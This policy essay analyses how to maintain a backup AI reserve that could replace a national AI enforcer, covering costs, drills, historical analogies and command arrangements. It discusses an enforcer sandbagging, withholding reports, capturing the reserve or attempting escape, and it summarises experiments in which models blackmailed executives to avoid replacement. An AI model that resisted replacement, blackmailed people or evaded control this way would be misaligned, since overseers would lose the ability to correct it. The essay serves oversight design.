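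Meanwhile, the opponents improve. METR measures AI progress by the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of this measure, which requires success 80 percent of the time. Anthropic also gave a figure of roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). If a reserve was level with its opponents when officials froze it, and the length of task doubles every *D* months, then after *m* months the opponents can complete tasks longer by a factor of:

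2^(*m*/*D*)

If AI time horizons double every four months, a reserve frozen for a year would face opponents with eight times its time horizon. This multiple depends heavily on the doubling time, which METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019.

| Age of the reserve | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 196 days |
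|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.6 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 year | 17 times | 8 times | 3.6 times |
| 2 years | About 290 times | 64 times | 13 times |

METR later corrected its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. It also warns that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The strongest models reached that level in spring 2026, so any claim about the pace since then is partly extrapolation.

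A rogue AI doesn't become eight times harder to stop when its reach grows eightfold. It might be an open-weight model well behind the frontier, or a small model running on household devices. In Engels and colleagues' Wargames experiment, more capable models escaped about as often as less capable ones. An old reserve could still disconnect a data centre, but its ability to find programs that were trying to hide would become outdated sooner.

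A reserve can stop affecting the enforcer's behaviour while it still has some coverage. In the earlier illustration, it had no effect when its coverage was below 25 percent. A reserve whose coverage began at 60 percent and halved every year would fall below that level after about 15 months, even if it started up perfectly every time.

### Unannounced drills

An unannounced drill in which the reserve takes over can reveal both broken equipment and staff who are out of practice. If the team knows the date, it will renew the expired passwords the week before, and officials will learn only that the reserve works when it has a week to prepare. The enforcer could stay ready during the drill and step in if the reserve missed something serious.

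Proving that a reserve is reliable takes many drills. In an earlier comparison, a reserve had to start about 86 percent of the time to match three active enforcers that shared the work. To be 95 percent confident that a reserve meets that standard, officials would need about 20 successful drills in a row. At one drill a month, this would take 20 months, and by then the reserve would probably have changed enough to make the first results doubtful.

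Drills also have to use up-to-date opponents. If a reserve catches every imitation of last year's rogue AI, officials know that it is connected and running, but not whether it can catch newer ones. They could ask an outside team to write new test cases before each drill and keep them secret from both the reserve and the enforcer.

For human teams, the review of procedural skills suggests refresher training well before six months have passed. The evidence for matching the training to the job is weaker. In the data Arthur and colleagues collected, people lost much more skill when they were tested under different conditions from the training, but only four data points had different conditions. It would still be sensible to practise with the tools and communication lines the team would have in an emergency, and also to practise without any.

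### Rotating the reserve into live duty

Officials could also give the reserve real work for short periods, such as policing a tenth of the country's networks for one week every quarter. This would keep its accounts and connections in use and its staff in practice. Afterwards, the enforcer could search the same networks for anything the reserve had missed, so officials could measure the reserve's coverage on real cases.

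This schedule would sacrifice little protection. If the enforcer's protection is worth 100 a year and the reserve covers 60 percent of it, the loss is about 0.3 a year, as long as nothing that slips through has time to spread. But opponents would be able to observe the reserve, and the more often it worked, the more it would bring the risks of running several active enforcers, such as hijacking and collusion.

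Rotation may not be enough to maintain people's skills either. The Polish doctors were in effect on a rotation, working some days with AI and some without, and their unaided detection still fell. If their skills really did decline, a human team might need longer periods without AI than an occasional day. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American, "There is no established solution against deskilling right now".

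### Refreshing the reserve without copying the enforcer

Drills and rotation don't make an old model more capable, so officials would also have to update or replace it on a schedule. With a four-month doubling time, a refresh every six months would limit the opponents' lead to a factor of about 2.8, compared with 8 for a yearly refresh. But a new model brings new faults, and successful drills with the old one are little evidence of how it will perform. If officials had chosen an older model because people had studied it for longer, they would also lose some of that advantage at every refresh. They could reduce the risk by keeping the previous version until the new one had passed several drills.

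Choosing what to update the reserve with is harder. The enforcer's incident reports, detection rules and labelled examples are the obvious material, because the enforcer sees more rogue AI than anyone else. But a reserve that learned from them would also learn to ignore whatever the enforcer ignores, which would increase β, the share of the enforcer's failures that also disable the reserve. If the enforcer was deliberately sparing some offenders, the reserve would learn from its records to spare them too.

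Let *p* be the chance that the reserve fails for reasons of its own, including being out of date. When the enforcer has failed, the chance that the reserve also fails is β + (1 − β)*p*. The table compares three reserves, again with invented numbers.

| Reserve | β | *p* | Chance that it fails too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not updated | 0.05 | 0.25 | 29% |
| Updated from the enforcer's work | 0.30 | 0.05 | 34% |
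| Updated from separate sources | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10% |

In this case, updating the reserve from the enforcer's work makes it less useful than leaving it alone. Updating would help only if β stayed below 0.25. Officials can't easily measure β that precisely, so updating would be a gamble, even though the updated reserve would look better in every ordinary test.

Sources separate from the enforcer are the best option but the hardest to build. They could include reports from victims, raw records from the reserve's own sensors, and cases that human investigators or allied governments had independently confirmed. These sources would cover fewer incidents than the enforcer's files, so the reserve would probably stay somewhat behind the enforcer.

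Some of the enforcer's information is safer to share with the reserve than the rest. Staff can check the address of a server that a rogue AI has used, but a rule for deciding what counts as suspicious depends on the enforcer's judgement. Officials could pass on the checked facts every day and let a separate team write the reserve's rules. They could also keep an older version of the reserve that has never seen the enforcer's work, and run both versions on the same test cases. If the updated version began to miss things that the older one caught, they would have reason to suspect the material it had learned from.

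## What an idle reserve costs and who keeps paying

Every year, officials have to fund tests, refresher training and new models for a system they may never use. The people who control budgets often close reserves even when the calculations justify keeping them.

### What there is to pay for

Computing power is likely to be the largest expense for an AI reserve in hot standby. Suppose the reserve needs 1,000 specialised chips that rent for $2 an hour each (both numbers are invented). Renting them all year would cost about $17.5 million. A warm reserve might rent only 50 and pay the provider a tenth of the normal price to keep the other 950 available on demand, for a total of about $2.5 million a year. But the government would then depend on the provider to hand over those chips when other customers wanted them too.

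Staff are expensive because emergencies can happen at any hour. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for holidays and illness, so keeping ten people on shift takes about 50. The government also has to pay for software licences, guaranteed access to any rival's model it relies on, and an outside team to write new test cases.

Keeping the reserve idle also means giving up the useful work it could do, which is a less visible loss. Its analysts could be patching vulnerable computers or looking for rogue AI that the enforcer has missed. Officials should count this loss separately only for resources they can't easily buy more of. If extra chips are available, a government that needs more for another job can rent them, so the rent already accounts for setting some aside. Experienced analysts are harder to find, so their salaries may understate what the country loses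 by keeping them on standby.

### When holding a reserve pays

Holding a reserve is worthwhile if:

*k* < *q* × *r* × *A* × *L* + *D*

- *k* is the yearly cost of holding the reserve, including any benefit forgone.
- *q* is the chance that officials will need it in a given year.
- *r* is its coverage.
- *A* is the chance that it works when they need it.
- *L* is the loss they would suffer in that emergency without a reserve.
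- *D* is the yearly value of any improvement in the enforcer's behaviour.

The cost *k* is separate from the running cost in the dismissal condition, which officials pay only after the reserve has taken over. A good record in drills may overstate *A*, which must account for causes that would disable the enforcer and the reserve at the same time.

Suppose *q* is 2 percent, *r* is 0.6, *L* is 1,000 and *D* is zero. If the reserve works 80 percent of the time, its expected benefit is 0.02 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 9.6 a year. If it works only 40 percent of the time, the benefit is 4.8. A reserve that costs 6 a year is therefore worth keeping only if officials maintain it.

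Officials may be tempted to keep the reserve but cut its maintenance. If this reduced the cost from 6 to 4 and *A* from 0.8 to 0.4, the reserve would still be worth slightly more than it cost, but officials would have lost 4.8 in value to save 2. The cut would also be hard to notice before the next test or emergency.

A government that doesn't want to rely on deterrence can leave *D* at zero, as in this example.

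### Why the numbers don't settle it

No country has yet had to replace a national AI enforcer, so nobody has records for estimating *q* or *L*. The table shows the yearly benefit of the well-maintained reserve for different guesses at these values.

| Yearly chance of need | Loss of 200 | Loss of 1,000 | Loss of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 2.4 | 12 |
| 2% | 1.9 | 9.6 | 48 |
| 5% | 4.8 | 24 | 120 |

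None of these guesses is absurd, yet the reserve is worth 250 times as much in one corner of the table as in the opposite corner. At a cost of 6, it would be a waste of money in four of the nine cases.

Waiting for more evidence doesn't help much. If the loss is 1,000, the reserve breaks even when *q* is 1.25 percent. Officials would need about 240 years without an emergency to be 95 percent confident that *q* was below that level, and AI would be very different by then.

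Multiplying averages can also overstate a reserve's benefit, because a reserve is likely to do worst in the worst emergencies. Suppose half of all emergencies are mild, with a loss of 100 and coverage of 0.9, and the other half are severe, with a loss of 1,900 and coverage of 0.3. The average loss is still 1,000 and the average coverage is still 0.6. But the reserve prevents an average loss of only 330 when it works, not 600, so its yearly benefit is 5.3 instead of 9.6, and a reserve costing 6 would no longer be worth it.

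The rule is therefore more useful for comparing reserves than for deciding whether to have one. It shows what officials would have to believe to justify each design. A cold reserve costing 1 a year with the same coverage and reliability would break even at a *q* of about 0.2 percent. That would be much easier to justify, although the cold reserve's slower switchover would probably lower its coverage.

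### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

Article 14 of the European Union's *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2025) established a standby reserve of private cybersecurity companies that help governments respond to major incidents. The European Parliament's resolution on the proposal, *Cyber Solidarity Act* (2024), cites treaty articles on industrial competitiveness and financial rules, not defence. Accordingly, one of the Act's stated aims is to strengthen European industry, so the reserve has some supporters who would benefit from it even in a year without attacks.

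ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the EU Cybersecurity Reserve. According to ENISA's *How will the EU Cybersecurity Reserve be funded?*, an agreement signed in August 2025 provides €36 million over three years, or €12 million a year for the whole EU. ENISA's own spending commitments for 2025 were €26.7 million, according to its *Consolidated Annual Activity Report 2025* (2026).

Under the Act, companies may commit services to the Reserve in advance. If no incident requires those services, they must be convertible into work that prepares for incidents, such as exercises or training. Each company has to state its conversion terms when it bids. ENISA's *EU Cybersecurity Reserve* presents conversion as a way to use EU money effectively.

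Most of the work in the figures published so far is preparation. DCOD's *Rapport annuel consolidé 2025 de l'ENISA* (2026), a Swiss summary of ENISA's report, counts 145 support services in 2025, including 75 penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system), 23 exercises and 16 incident retainers, which keep responders on call. DCOD attributes all 145 to the Reserve. But ENISA was still moving to the Reserve from an older programme, the Cybersecurity Support Action, that year, so the total probably includes some work done under the older programme.

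The public knows much less about emergencies. In May 2026, Moldova was the only country outside the EU to have benefited, according to Pisonero Hernández's *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine*. ENISA told her that it couldn't give details of the services or their users. Help Net Security's *Ukraine can now tap EU cyber support during major attacks* (2026) reported in June that Ukraine had gained access too. Users have two months to report on the help they received, but these reports go to officials. Secrecy is understandable while a victim is still vulnerable, but it makes the Reserve harder to defend in a budget debate.

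The Reserve has two limits as a model for AI enforcement. ENISA can take up to 48 hours just to decide whether to help an EU government that requests it, and rogue copies that doubled every two days could double before that decision arrived. Because one pool serves every member state, the Act also sets criteria for ranking simultaneous requests, including severity and likely impact. A rogue AI that attacked many countries at once would make them compete for help.

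### Power stations that stay out of the market

Several European countries pay power stations to wait for electricity shortages. Unlike the Cybersecurity Reserve, these strategic reserves must stay idle until they are needed. Under the EU's 2019 electricity market regulation, a station in a strategic reserve can't sell power on the market at any time during its contract. Grid operators may call on it only when they are likely to run out of their usual means of balancing supply and demand.

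The station stays idle on most days, when it could be selling electricity, so that it has spare output in a shortage. If it could sell whenever prices rose, it would probably already be running when a shortage came. Its sales would also lower prices, which would discourage other companies from building the capacity that prevents shortages.

A reserve can still make people careless if they can call on it at little cost. To discourage this, the regulation sets a very high price for companies that are short of power while the reserve is running. The price must be at least the estimated cost of a blackout to consumers, or above the limit on ordinary short-term trades, which gives companies a strong reason not to rely on the reserve. The Cybersecurity Reserve tries to prevent the same carelessness by requiring users to take all appropriate measures of their own before they receive help. An AI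 reserve would need a similar price or condition, or the people it protected might neglect their own security.

Another problem with paying for availability is that the owner of an old power station can exaggerate how close it is to closing to get a reserve contract. Similarly, an AI company might announce that it is retiring an older model it had planned to keep running anyway, then wait for a government to pay to preserve it.

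### The closure of Loran-C

Loran-C was a US radio navigation system that could have served as a backup to GPS. It sent powerful signals from ground stations, whereas GPS satellites send weak signals that are easy to jam. The two systems gave similar information using very different technology, so few causes would have disabled both. According to NCSLI Measure's *The End of an Era* (2010), nearly all estimates put Loran's running costs below $40 million a year, or about a fifth of the cost of launching one GPS satellite.

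In 2006, an independent team led by Bradford Parkinson, one of the main designers of GPS, unanimously recommended finishing eLoran, an improved version of Loran, and keeping it as the national backup for GPS for 20 years. But in May 2009, President Obama cited Loran as an example of government waste, saying the country kept funding obsolete technology that "serves no government function" and had very few remaining users.

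Congress allowed the closure that October, provided the Coast Guard certified that it wouldn't harm maritime safety and the Department of Homeland Security certified that the country didn't need the system as a backup to GPS. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010) confirms that both did, and most of the stations went off the air in February 2010.

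Eight months later, another law told Homeland Security to complete a study of whether the country needed a single domestic backup to GPS. *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*, a history on the US government's GPS website, lists two later laws. A 2014 law temporarily stopped the government from dismantling what was left of Loran, which Congress had funded without calling it a backup and then closed. A 2018 law ordered a land-based backup for GPS's timing signals, but only "subject to the availability of appropriations", so the money was not guaranteed.

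The closure may have saved less than the government claimed. *Avoiding a Homeland Security Error that Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (2010), a paper from the think tank FPRI opposing the closure, calls the official figure of $190 million dubious because it leaves out the costs of shutting down, demolishing and cleaning up the sites.

The holding-cost rule helps explain why each side could think it was right. Suppose a serious GPS failure would cost $10 billion, and Loran had an 80 percent chance of working, in which case it would have prevented 60 percent of the loss. At $40 million a year, Loran would have paid for itself if the chance of such a failure was above about 0.8 percent a year. Nobody could have proved whether it was above or below that.

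But 60 percent coverage is a generous assumption for Loran. A ship or telephone network can't use a backup signal without a receiver, and by 2010 few users had one. Manufacturers didn't want to build eLoran receivers until the government made a long-term commitment, and without receivers it was nearly impossible to show that eLoran was useful. Doubt about the system's future therefore helped keep its coverage low. An AI reserve could have the same problem if network owners refused to install its sensors because they expected the government to cancel it.

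### Why a useful reserve looks wasteful

If *q*, the yearly chance that the reserve is needed, is 2 percent, the reserve has an 82 percent chance of sitting unused for ten years. A minister who serves for four years has a 92 percent chance of leaving office before anyone needs it. Cutting the reserve would definitely save money now, and any resulting disaster would probably happen under a successor. If the reserve also deters the enforcer from misconduct, it looks even less necessary, because nobody sees the offences it prevents.

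Loran's supporters saved it several times in the 1990s and again under President George W. Bush, but they had to win every time to keep it. If a reserve has a 10 percent chance of cancellation each year and a 2 percent chance of an emergency, the cancellation is about five times as likely to come first.

New technology is easier to get funded than an idle reserve. In July 2026, the EU presented a plan on AI and cybersecurity that mentions €200 million for developing European capabilities, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ παρουσιάζει σχέδιο δράσης για AI και κυβερνοασφάλεια* (2026). That is more than five times the Cybersecurity Reserve's budget, though the comparison is only suggestive because the two sums pay for different things.

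Competition also pushes companies to drop the reserve. If two companies bid to police a country's networks, and the work costs each of them 20, the one that also keeps a reserve costing 6 has to charge at least 26 to cover its costs. The customer can't easily tell that the cheaper bid leaves out the reserve. Countries are similarly tempted to leave the reserve to their neighbours, because rogue AI crosses borders. If a reserve costing 6 were worth 1.5 to each of ten neighbouring countries, it would be worth 15 to them together, but no country would gain enough to pay for it alone.

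### What dual use gives up

Giving the reserve other work in quiet years would answer complaints about waste, but its staff and chips may then be busy when officials need them.

Suppose other users pay half the cost of the reserve in the main example, reducing it from 6 to 3. The dedicated reserve had a net benefit of 9.6 − 6 = 3.6, so the shared one does better only if its chance of working stays above 55 percent. If that chance fell from 80 to 40 percent, the net benefit would be 4.8 − 3 = 1.8, half that of the dedicated reserve despite the lower cost.

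Records from normal times can badly overstate how much capacity will be free in a crisis. Chips may be idle nine days out of ten, but an attack that disables the enforcer could also send banks and hospitals looking for computing power and specialists. A private company in the reserve might then have to choose between serving the government and serving its largest customer.

Trainers can stop an exercise within minutes, but a team halfway through rebuilding a hospital's network can't simply leave, and a chip that runs a public service can't switch to enforcement without cutting off its users. Using the reserve for exercises is therefore one of the safer forms of dual use, as long as officials don't use up the year's expert days too early. If a contract buys 100 days and training has used 90 of them by November, the reserve has only ten left for an attack in December.

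Officials could test a shared reserve by recalling it without notice and measuring how much of it arrives. They could also keep a small core that does no work except drills, and use shared capacity only to expand it. The core would start the most urgent work, such as disconnecting infected machines, while the rest of the reserve finished or abandoned its other jobs.

### Levies, mandates and longer budgets

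The table compares dual use with three other ways to keep a reserve funded. The entries are judgements, since nobody has tried these arrangements for an AI enforcement reserve.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual use | Taxpayers and other users | Visible results in quiet years | Capacity may be busy in a crisis |
| Levy on developers | Developers and their customers | Less competition with other public spending | Some developers can avoid it |
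| Mandated capacity | Each company covered by the rule | Companies with reserves aren't undercut | Companies may do the minimum |
| Multi-year funding | Taxpayers | Staff and suppliers can plan ahead | Money may go to an outdated system |

A levy would make the companies whose products create the risk pay for the reserve. A government could base the charge on the computing power a developer uses or the number of agents it runs. But foreign developers might refuse to pay, and the publisher of an open-weight model doesn't control how many copies other people run. The largest payers might also expect to influence how the reserve treats their models. Officials could limit that influence by fixing the rate in law and sending the money to a fund that no single developer can cut off.

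Mandated capacity would help most with the competition problem. If every bidder for an enforcement contract had to keep a reserve, the careful company in the earlier example would no longer lose for charging 26 instead of 20. The rule would have to specify what the reserve must be able to do. If it only required a number of chips, a company could comply with old hardware in the same building as the enforcer, which would be cheap and probably useless in a power cut. The government would therefore have to pay for inspectors and unannounced drills.

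Multi-year funding spares a reserve from having to fight for its budget every year, and might have persuaded manufacturers to build eLoran receivers. But three years, the length of the Cybersecurity Reserve's agreement, is a long time in AI, and Obama was right that a system can outlive its original purpose. A government could commit money to the task instead of to a particular model, and let the reserve's managers replace the technology as it ages. It could also withhold part of each year's payment until the reserve had passed a drill against current opponents, which would give the managers a reason to spend money on maintenance, otherwise the easiest expense to cut.

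## Who commands the reserve, and whether it restrains or provokes the enforcer

A reserve strong enough to replace the enforcer could also be dangerous. Its commander could turn it on the public, and an enforcer that expected to be replaced might act before the reserve was ready. Rulers who fear their own armies have a similar problem. Many use counterbalancing, keeping presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the army's command so that the army can't easily seize power.

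### How parallel forces affect coups

The political scientist Erica De Bruin has collected data on security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. She used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to find out who supervised each force, how large and well equipped it was, and where it was based (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). This let her identify the forces that could realistically oppose an army.

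De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, combined statistics with 16 case studies and found that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance the military with other security forces. In Good Authority's *Trump wants Venezuela's military to remove its president*, she writes that plotters fail almost twice as often when the ruler has at least three security forces.

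Parallel forces could stop a coup by making it harder for plotters to coordinate or by fighting back. Case studies of 12 failed coups and four successful ones mostly support the second explanation. After a successful coup, the army would probably disband the parallel forces or take them over, so even guards who don't care about the ruler have a reason to resist.

However, De Bruin did not find that counterbalancing reduces the number of coup attempts. The odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force. Officers tend to dislike new institutions that compete with them for money and recruits, so the new force may have provoked them. But rulers who already expect a coup are more likely to create such a force. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of her 2020 book, De Bruin acknowledges that her data can't rule out this explanation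 for the rise.

The type of force may also matter. New militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. The result for guards is weak evidence that they are safe, since one of her examples of failed counterbalancing is Ghana in the 1960s, where Kwame Nkrumah had created a presidential guard.

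In the paper *Will there be blood?*, De Bruin (2019) studied 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017 and found that they were no more violent when the ruler had counterbalanced the army. But in her book she finds that an armed counterweight makes a coup attempt more likely to escalate into civil war. Both could be true if counterweights make little difference to most coups but turn a few into much longer conflicts.

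Other researchers doubt that counterbalancing keeps rulers safe overall. Gutmann, of the University of Hamburg, says his own research left him unimpressed with its ability to prevent coups, and he wants to see whether De Bruin's results hold under other measures of it. Albrecht's *The Myth of Coup-proofing* found that in the Middle East and North Africa between 1950 and 2013, the risk of losing power to a coup stayed constant over a ruler's time in office, even in autocracies that had taken precautions. These doubts are compatible with De Bruin's main result, because rulers would fall just as often if a new force halved the success rate of coups but doubled the number of attempts.

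### How far the comparison holds for AI

The main reason parallel forces resist coups may not apply to an AI reserve. Guards fight coups because they would lose their jobs or their independence, but an AI might not care about either. A human team would have something to lose, and so would a rival developer that hoped to win the enforcement contract. If the reserve were a dormant older model, officials would have to rely on its training instead of its self-interest.

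AI systems also differ from soldiers because people can copy, inspect and retrain them:

- Copying helps both sides. Officials can store a clean version of the reserve and restore it after an attack. But an enforcer that broke into the reserve's computers could replace the reserve with a copy of itself, which no army can do to a presidential guard.
- Inspection lets officials stage a fake crisis a thousand times and record what the enforcer does. A general would notice after the first one. An AI might notice too, and behave well only because it suspected a test.
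- Retraining could remove an enforcer's hostility to being replaced before officials announced the reserve. It would also give great power to the person in charge of training, who could make either system loyal to one faction.

McMahon and Slantchev (2015) point out in *The Guardianship Dilemma* that stronger outside enemies give an army more reason to stay loyal, because soldiers who overthrow their government must then defeat those enemies themselves. An enforcer that seized control would likewise have to deal with the rogue AI it had been fighting, but this would restrain the enforcer only if the rogue AI threatened something the enforcer cared about.

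De Bruin also limits her claims to traditional military coups in countries where norms against coups are weaker than in the United States. Her work is therefore more useful for identifying what could go wrong with a reserve than for predicting how often it would.

### Four ways an enforcer could respond

An enforcer could keep the reserve poorly informed without openly refusing to cooperate. It could send incident reports a week late, remove details for "security reasons" or change the file format every month. Officials could prevent much of this by having network sensors send their data directly to both systems. They could also set deadlines for the remaining reports and count how many arrive on time.

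The enforcer might also respond by arguing that the reserve should close. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes audit prompts about an assistant that opposes its own replacement by citing transition risks, sunk costs or irreplaceable capabilities. These prompts describe a suspected behaviour and are not evidence that any deployed model has it. Such arguments are difficult for officials to judge because all three might be correct. The people who closed Loran-C made similar arguments without anyone having to deceive them.

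One way to detect bias is to ask for the same advice from different positions. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asks models whether a company should replace its current AI system, with the model cast as the current system, the proposed replacement or a neutral adviser. Some questions ask whether to go ahead with the switch and others whether to cancel it, which helps to separate a model that favours itself from one that tends to say yes. If an enforcer recommended the switch in 80 of 100 cases as a neutral adviser but in only 30 when it was the system at risk, officials would have good reason to discount its advice about the reserve.

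An enforcer could also capture the reserve. It might gain control of the reserve's accounts, or write the software updates that the reserve installs. The company behind the enforcer could buy the reserve's supplier or hire its best analysts. Officials could ban such purchases by contract and refuse any update from the enforcer, but they can't stop analysts from changing jobs. Capture would be worse than abolition, because officials would still believe they had a replacement.

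The enforcer's most dangerous response is to act before the reserve is ready. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an enforcer has a 2 percent chance each year of trying to escape human control, and that half of attempts would succeed. The risk of a successful escape is then 1 percent a year. If the chance of an attempt doubles while officials are still building the reserve, the risk rises to 2 percent. Once the reserve is ready, attempts return to their old rate and only a quarter succeed, so the risk falls to 0.5 percent.

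A reserve that takes a year to build needs two more years to make up for the extra risk, while one built in three months needs only six more months. The best time to build is before the enforcer has much power, when an early revolt by it would probably fail. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) starts from recent findings that the timing of dictators' precautions against coups is also essential to their success.

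An enforcer can do harm by failing to act. Paine (2022) points out that an army can also be disloyal by failing to defend the ruler against an uprising. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they may have little reason to save the old one. In Tunisia in 2010 and 2011, officers whom the regime had neglected in favour of the police refused to use force to keep it in power. An enforcer could similarly let a few rogue systems through while officials debate its future. This would be hard to prove and would make the enforcer seem more necessary.

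### Giving an enforcer a reason to accept replacement

A reserve can make good behaviour less attractive if officials might dismiss an enforcer that has done nothing wrong. In Clymer and colleagues' example, a more than 10 percent chance of getting caught was enough to deter an AI that earned 0.9 by behaving. If the AI expects a 50 percent chance of replacement even when it behaves, and places no value on being retired, behaving is worth only 0.45, and the chance of getting caught has to be above 55 percent to deter it.

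Officials could reduce this danger by making retirement better than punishment. If the AI valued an honourable retirement at 0.6, behaving would be worth 0.75, and a 25 percent chance of getting caught would be enough to deter misconduct. Officials might promise to store a retired enforcer's weights and perhaps run it again for other work. They would have to withhold these benefits from an enforcer dismissed for misconduct, or they would weaken the deterrent.

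Clymer and colleagues discuss more generous rewards, such as giving an AI control of a large server after several years of good work. They warn that such resources could help it cause harm, and that an AI with very ambitious goals might not find them tempting. Their approach also assumes the AI's weights are secure. A published rule on what justifies dismissal would be a safer start, and would reassure a company that feared losing its contract for political reasons.

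### Experiments on models that face replacement

The best-known experiment on models facing replacement, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), put 16 leading models from several developers to work in fictional companies, where they could read and send emails without approval. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. The company's plans also conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions.

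Many of the models threatened to reveal the affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. For some models, either the threat of replacement or the conflict of goals was enough on its own to cause misconduct. With neither, the models almost never misbehaved. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the misconduct but didn't eliminate it.

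The setting was highly artificial, since the researchers put the compromising emails in plain view and left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55 percent of runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that it was a test.

An enforcer would have better opportunities for blackmail than the models in the experiment. Its job is to inspect other people's networks, so it might know compromising facts about many of the officials who could dismiss it. Officials could limit this by letting it see network traffic and which programs are running, but not the contents of messages, though it would then miss some rogue AI.

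Later models have done better in these tests, but it is hard to know how much better. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that the model showed much less of this misconduct but often recognised when it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals connected with that recognition, some misconduct increased. Resistance to shutdown hasn't disappeared, since every model in the 2026 peer-preservation experiments sometimes protected another AI.

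Blackmail is an extreme case, and milder resistance may be more common. The scoring guide in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) counts a model as resisting if it pleads, delays, bargains, plays on the user's guilt, asks the user to object on its behalf or tries to secure a backup copy of itself. Cooperating with the handover counts as acceptance. Polite resistance still counts as resistance, so an enforcer that courteously asked for six more months would be resisting.

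A strict version of that standard would have a serious drawback for enforcement, because officials would want the enforcer to warn them if the reserve really wasn't ready. An honest warning and a self-serving one could use the same words, so officials should check the claim with a drill instead of trying to judge the motive.

### When to activate the reserve

An alarm that goes off too easily causes needless handovers, each with its own gap in protection. An alarm that goes off too late may leave the reserve facing more rogue copies than it can remove. Let *p* be the chance that the enforcer has really failed, *C* the cost of a needless handover, and *L* the loss that activation would prevent if the failure is real. Officials should activate the reserve when:

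*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *C* is 10 and *L* is 90, they should act once they are 10 percent sure. When they were only just that sure, they would usually be wrong, and they should expect criticism for it.

Officials can also activate the reserve in stages. Suppose that starting it up to read alerts, without giving it any authority, causes a loss of 0.2 but would save 9.8 if the enforcer had failed. Officials should then start it once the chance of failure reaches 2 percent. They could decide on the full handover some hours later, with better evidence.

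Real failures are rare, so even an accurate check will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose officials check the enforcer every week, and the check wrongly reports a failure 1 percent of the time and detects 95 percent of real failures. If the chance of a real failure is 2 percent a year, they would get about 27 false alarms for every true one. If they waited for two independent checks to agree, about 78 percent of alarms would be true, and they would still detect 90 percent of real failures. But the second check takes time, and it adds little if both checks use the same data.

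The enforcer is the worst source of alarms about its own conduct. The table lists other signals for the three events that call for a reserve.

| Event | Possible signal | Why the signal might not come |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown | The enforcer's regular status message stops | A partly broken enforcer may keep sending it |
| Misconduct | Planted test cases, victims' reports or the reserve's own sensors | The enforcer may recognise the tests or block the sensors |
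| Withdrawal | Formal notice from the owner | The owner may delay it to keep customers |

Automatic activation works best when the enforcer breaks down, because a missing status message is easy to check and the reserve is needed quickly. A dishonest enforcer would keep sending the message, so activation for misconduct needs human judgement and evidence from several sources.

Evidence from the reserve alone shouldn't be enough to activate it. Its supplier may earn more once the reserve takes over, so the supplier has a reason to report enforcer failures that didn't happen. A government that let the reserve activate itself would be allowing it to seize power on its own judgment.

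Outside evaluators could supply some of the missing evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Such evaluators might learn about a fault in an enforcer's training months before it caused trouble on public networks. But from inside the laboratory, they couldn't see which rogue systems the enforcer was ignoring elsewhere, and they would depend on the company for access. A government could require the enforcement contract to let them report directly to the people who control the reserve.

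### Who holds the keys

The simplest arrangement is to let one executive, such as a president or minister, command the reserve. One person can decide quickly, and voters know whom to blame. But if that person also commands the enforcer, the reserve offers no protection against a leader who misuses both.

This concern is serious because rulers who build a parallel force to counterbalance the army often use it against their political opponents too. According to Good Authority, Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, created a special police force in 2017, supposedly to fight crime. Political opponents reported that it had targeted them, and a human rights group linked it to over 200 deaths in one year. Democracies, including India in its first years of independence, have also built such forces, so the danger depends on who controls the force and what other limits apply.

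Having several key-holders makes abuse harder without necessarily causing delay. Suppose each key-holder has a 90 percent chance of being reachable within an hour and a 2 percent chance of being willing to misuse the reserve, and that these chances are independent.

| Keys needed | Chance of activating within an hour | Chance that enough key-holders would misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 2% |
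| 2 of 3 | 97% | 0.12% |
| 3 of 3 | 73% | 0.0008% |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 0.008% |

Requiring two of three keys protects against abuse better than relying on one person, and also makes the reserve more likely to be usable. Requiring all three protects best against abuse but too often leaves the reserve unusable. The figures would be much worse if one president had appointed all the key-holders, or if they all relied on the same briefing from the enforcer. The figures also leave out the time the key-holders would spend arguing.

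An outside body, such as a court, a parliamentary committee or an international agency, is more independent of the executive but would probably be slower, as the EU's 48-hour limit for deciding on requests suggests. It may also lack technical staff and so have to trust one of the systems it is supposed to judge. An international body would face a further problem if the enforcer belonged to one of its most powerful members.

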